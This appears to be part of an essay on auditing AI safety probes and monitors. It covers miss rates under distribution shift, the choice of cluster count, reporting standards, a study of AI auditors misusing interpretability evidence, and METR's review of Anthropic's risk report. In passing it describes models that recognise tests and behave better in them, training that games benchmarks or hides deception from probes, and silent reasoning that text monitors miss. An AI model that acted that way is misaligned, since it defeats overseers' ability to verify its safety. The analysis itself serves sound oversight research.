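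### When use differs from the tests

All these numbers describe the population the auditor sampled. If a subtype makes up 0.5% of the sample but 20% of requests after release, an overall miss rate of 1% in testing could rise to about 20% in use. A larger sample from the same population would not fix this.

Attackers deliberately change the population by finding wording that the probe misses and reusing it, so their success depends on the probe's worst region rather than its average. They can also make many attempts. If a probe misses 1% of wordings and an attacker tries 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

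A model can also behave differently in tests. METR's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 came partly from the possibility that the model recognised artificial scenarios and behaved better in them. If a model does this, its test activations are recorded while it suspects a test, and both the clusters and the miss rates may differ when it doesn't suspect one.

Training can weaken the tests too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Mythos Preview, considers the risks of contamination and "Goodharting", which means improving a measure without improving what it stands for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. The same could happen to a probe if developers train a model until the probe stops flagging deception. The model might become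 less deceptive, or it might represent deception in a way the probe can't detect, perhaps as a new subtype. Keeping some tests out of training helps, but a good result on them still applies only to the model the auditor examined.

### Choosing a large K on purpose

Using a large cluster count can be reasonable even if the count isn't true. An auditor can divide the prompts into 50 groups simply to spread the tests widely, an aim Hennig calls constructive. This works even if the groups are arbitrary slices of one continuous cloud.

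Suppose the auditor runs six tests in each of the 50 groups. If the probe misses half the prompts in a group, the six tests there have a 98% chance of revealing at least one miss. That chance falls to 74% if the probe misses 20% of the prompts, and to 47% if it misses 10%. The tests will therefore usually find large blind spots but often miss smaller ones. The auditor can then collect more prompts in any group where a miss appears.

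Random testing would do worse on rare groups. A subtype with a 0.5% share gets only 1.5 of 300 random tests on average, and none 22% of the time. If the subtype has its own group, testing by group gives it six. The auditor then has to weight each group by its share of use when calculating an overall miss rate, because the tests no longer follow those shares.

This defence seems right, but it means the auditor should drop the premise that the concept has K subconcepts and the conclusion that the probe covers the concept. The auditor can claim only that the probe worked in each of 50 regions of a stated set of prompts, to the precision that six tests allow. If the collected prompts include no examples of some kind of violence, the probe will not be tested on it, however the prompts are divided.

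The auditor can also test the choice of K. A division is useful if testing guided by it finds more failures than random testing does with the same number of prompts. The auditor can use the same measure to compare the division with a human list of subtypes, such as the 16 kinds of deception.

### What to report instead of one number

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 conference participants, calls for measurements of AI risk that are precise and repeatable. It defines validity separately, as how well a tool measures what it is meant to measure. A cluster count can be repeatable without being valid, so an auditor should provide evidence of both.

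The auditor could repeat the safety analysis for a range of K, such as 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and report whether the conclusion changes. If the probe passes at every value, the uncertainty about K matters little for that conclusion. If it passes at 3 but fails in one group at 10, the auditor has found a weakness, whether or not the group is a true subconcept. The bounds widen as K rises, so the report should distinguish a group with observed misses from a group with too few tests.

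The selected K should also be reported with the results of repeating the whole procedure on fresh prompts from new templates. "BIC selected four components in 30% of repeats, five in 45% and six in 25%" is more informative than "five components". Running the procedure on data from a single cluster shows how often it reports several clusters when there is only one. If the claim is that the network learned the subconcepts, the same procedure should also be run on networks with random weights.

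The most important figure for the safety claim is the miss rate in the worst group, but choosing that group after seeing the results tends to overstate its miss rate. If the true miss rate is 5% in each of five groups, and each group has 60 tests, the worst observed rate averages 8.4%. The auditor can correct this by collecting new prompts for that group and reporting the rate on those alone. A bad group may also look acceptable by chance, which is a more serious error, so the report should include an upper bound on each group's miss rate.

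Finally, the auditor should fix the tests and the pass mark before seeing the results. METR criticised Anthropic for never specifying how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. Cotra criticises companies more broadly for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. For the hypothetical probe, such a claim could be that it will miss no more than 2% of 1,500 new prompts, and no more than 5% in any group, when a procedure published beforehand divides the prompts into 5, 10 and 20 groups.

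### How auditors use evidence from internals

Sound evidence can still mislead its readers. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how an AI auditor uses white-box evidence, which comes from another model's internals. Black-box evidence comes only from a model's inputs and outputs.

Yoo had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, audit 60 passages from AI laws and policies. It wrote a structured report on each passage under ten conditions, for 600 reports in total. The passage and the marking scheme stayed the same across conditions, but the evidence supplied with them varied. In the surface condition, the auditor received notes and selected quotations from the passage. In the white-box condition, it received information about how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, including descriptions of active sparse autoencoder features. A combined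 condition supplied both.

Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Grounding means the main claims rest on specific text in the passage. Misuse means the report overinterprets internal evidence, cites it too much or relies on irrelevant parts of it, so a lower score is better.

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
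| White-box | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

White-box evidence alone made the reports less grounded and less useful. Adding it to surface evidence made them slightly more useful but also increased misuse in all 60 cases. The combined package averaged about 23 items, compared with three, so the gain in usefulness may come from the extra material.

Yoo also gave the auditor white-box evidence that belonged to a different passage. The auditor cited it almost as often as the correct evidence, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. Reviewers scored 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In those reports, the auditor had understood the passage by reading it, then supported its findings with irrelevant evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

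The auditor preferred evidence that was easy to read. It cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder descriptions but only 3% of the steering results, which measured how changes to the activations affected the output. A statement such as "the model has five concepts of violence" is also easy to read and quote, so auditors might give a cluster count too much weight. Yoo's control suggests a test in which a reviewer receives the cluster analysis of a different concept under the label "violence". If the audit's conclusion stays the same, the count contributed nothing to it.

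The auditor and the model under study were both small, and a stronger auditor might notice a mismatch. Internal evidence could also add little in this task, because the passage contained everything the auditor needed. The results are a warning about how auditors use such evidence, but they don't measure its value for finding what a model conceals.

### Whether this evidence is useful now

METR's review of Anthropic's August report is closer to that question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

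METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence from models' internals mostly concerns whether a model is aligned, so it probably contributed little to METR's agreement. It would have to contribute more as models become more capable, because limited capability will then no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

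People who want to use such evidence now can point to weaknesses in the alternatives. Natarajan and colleagues cite work in which models reasoned silently while their written reasoning looked innocent. A monitor that reads only text would miss the silent reasoning. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. According to its summary of earlier comparisons, probes did at least as well as text-only monitors on several tasks, including predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be safe.

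Sceptics can cite other work described in the same summary, in which white-box methods did not measurably help an AI agent audit models for misalignment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of interpretability, and treats interpretability as one method among many.

The evidence favours using internals now as a supporting source, with more weight on the failures they reveal than on the absence of any. If a clustering leads an auditor to a group of violent prompts that the filter misses, anyone can confirm the failure by running those prompts, even if K was wrong. If the clustering reveals no such group, the auditor needs a representative sample, enough tests in each group, and some reason to think the method would have found one before claiming safety.
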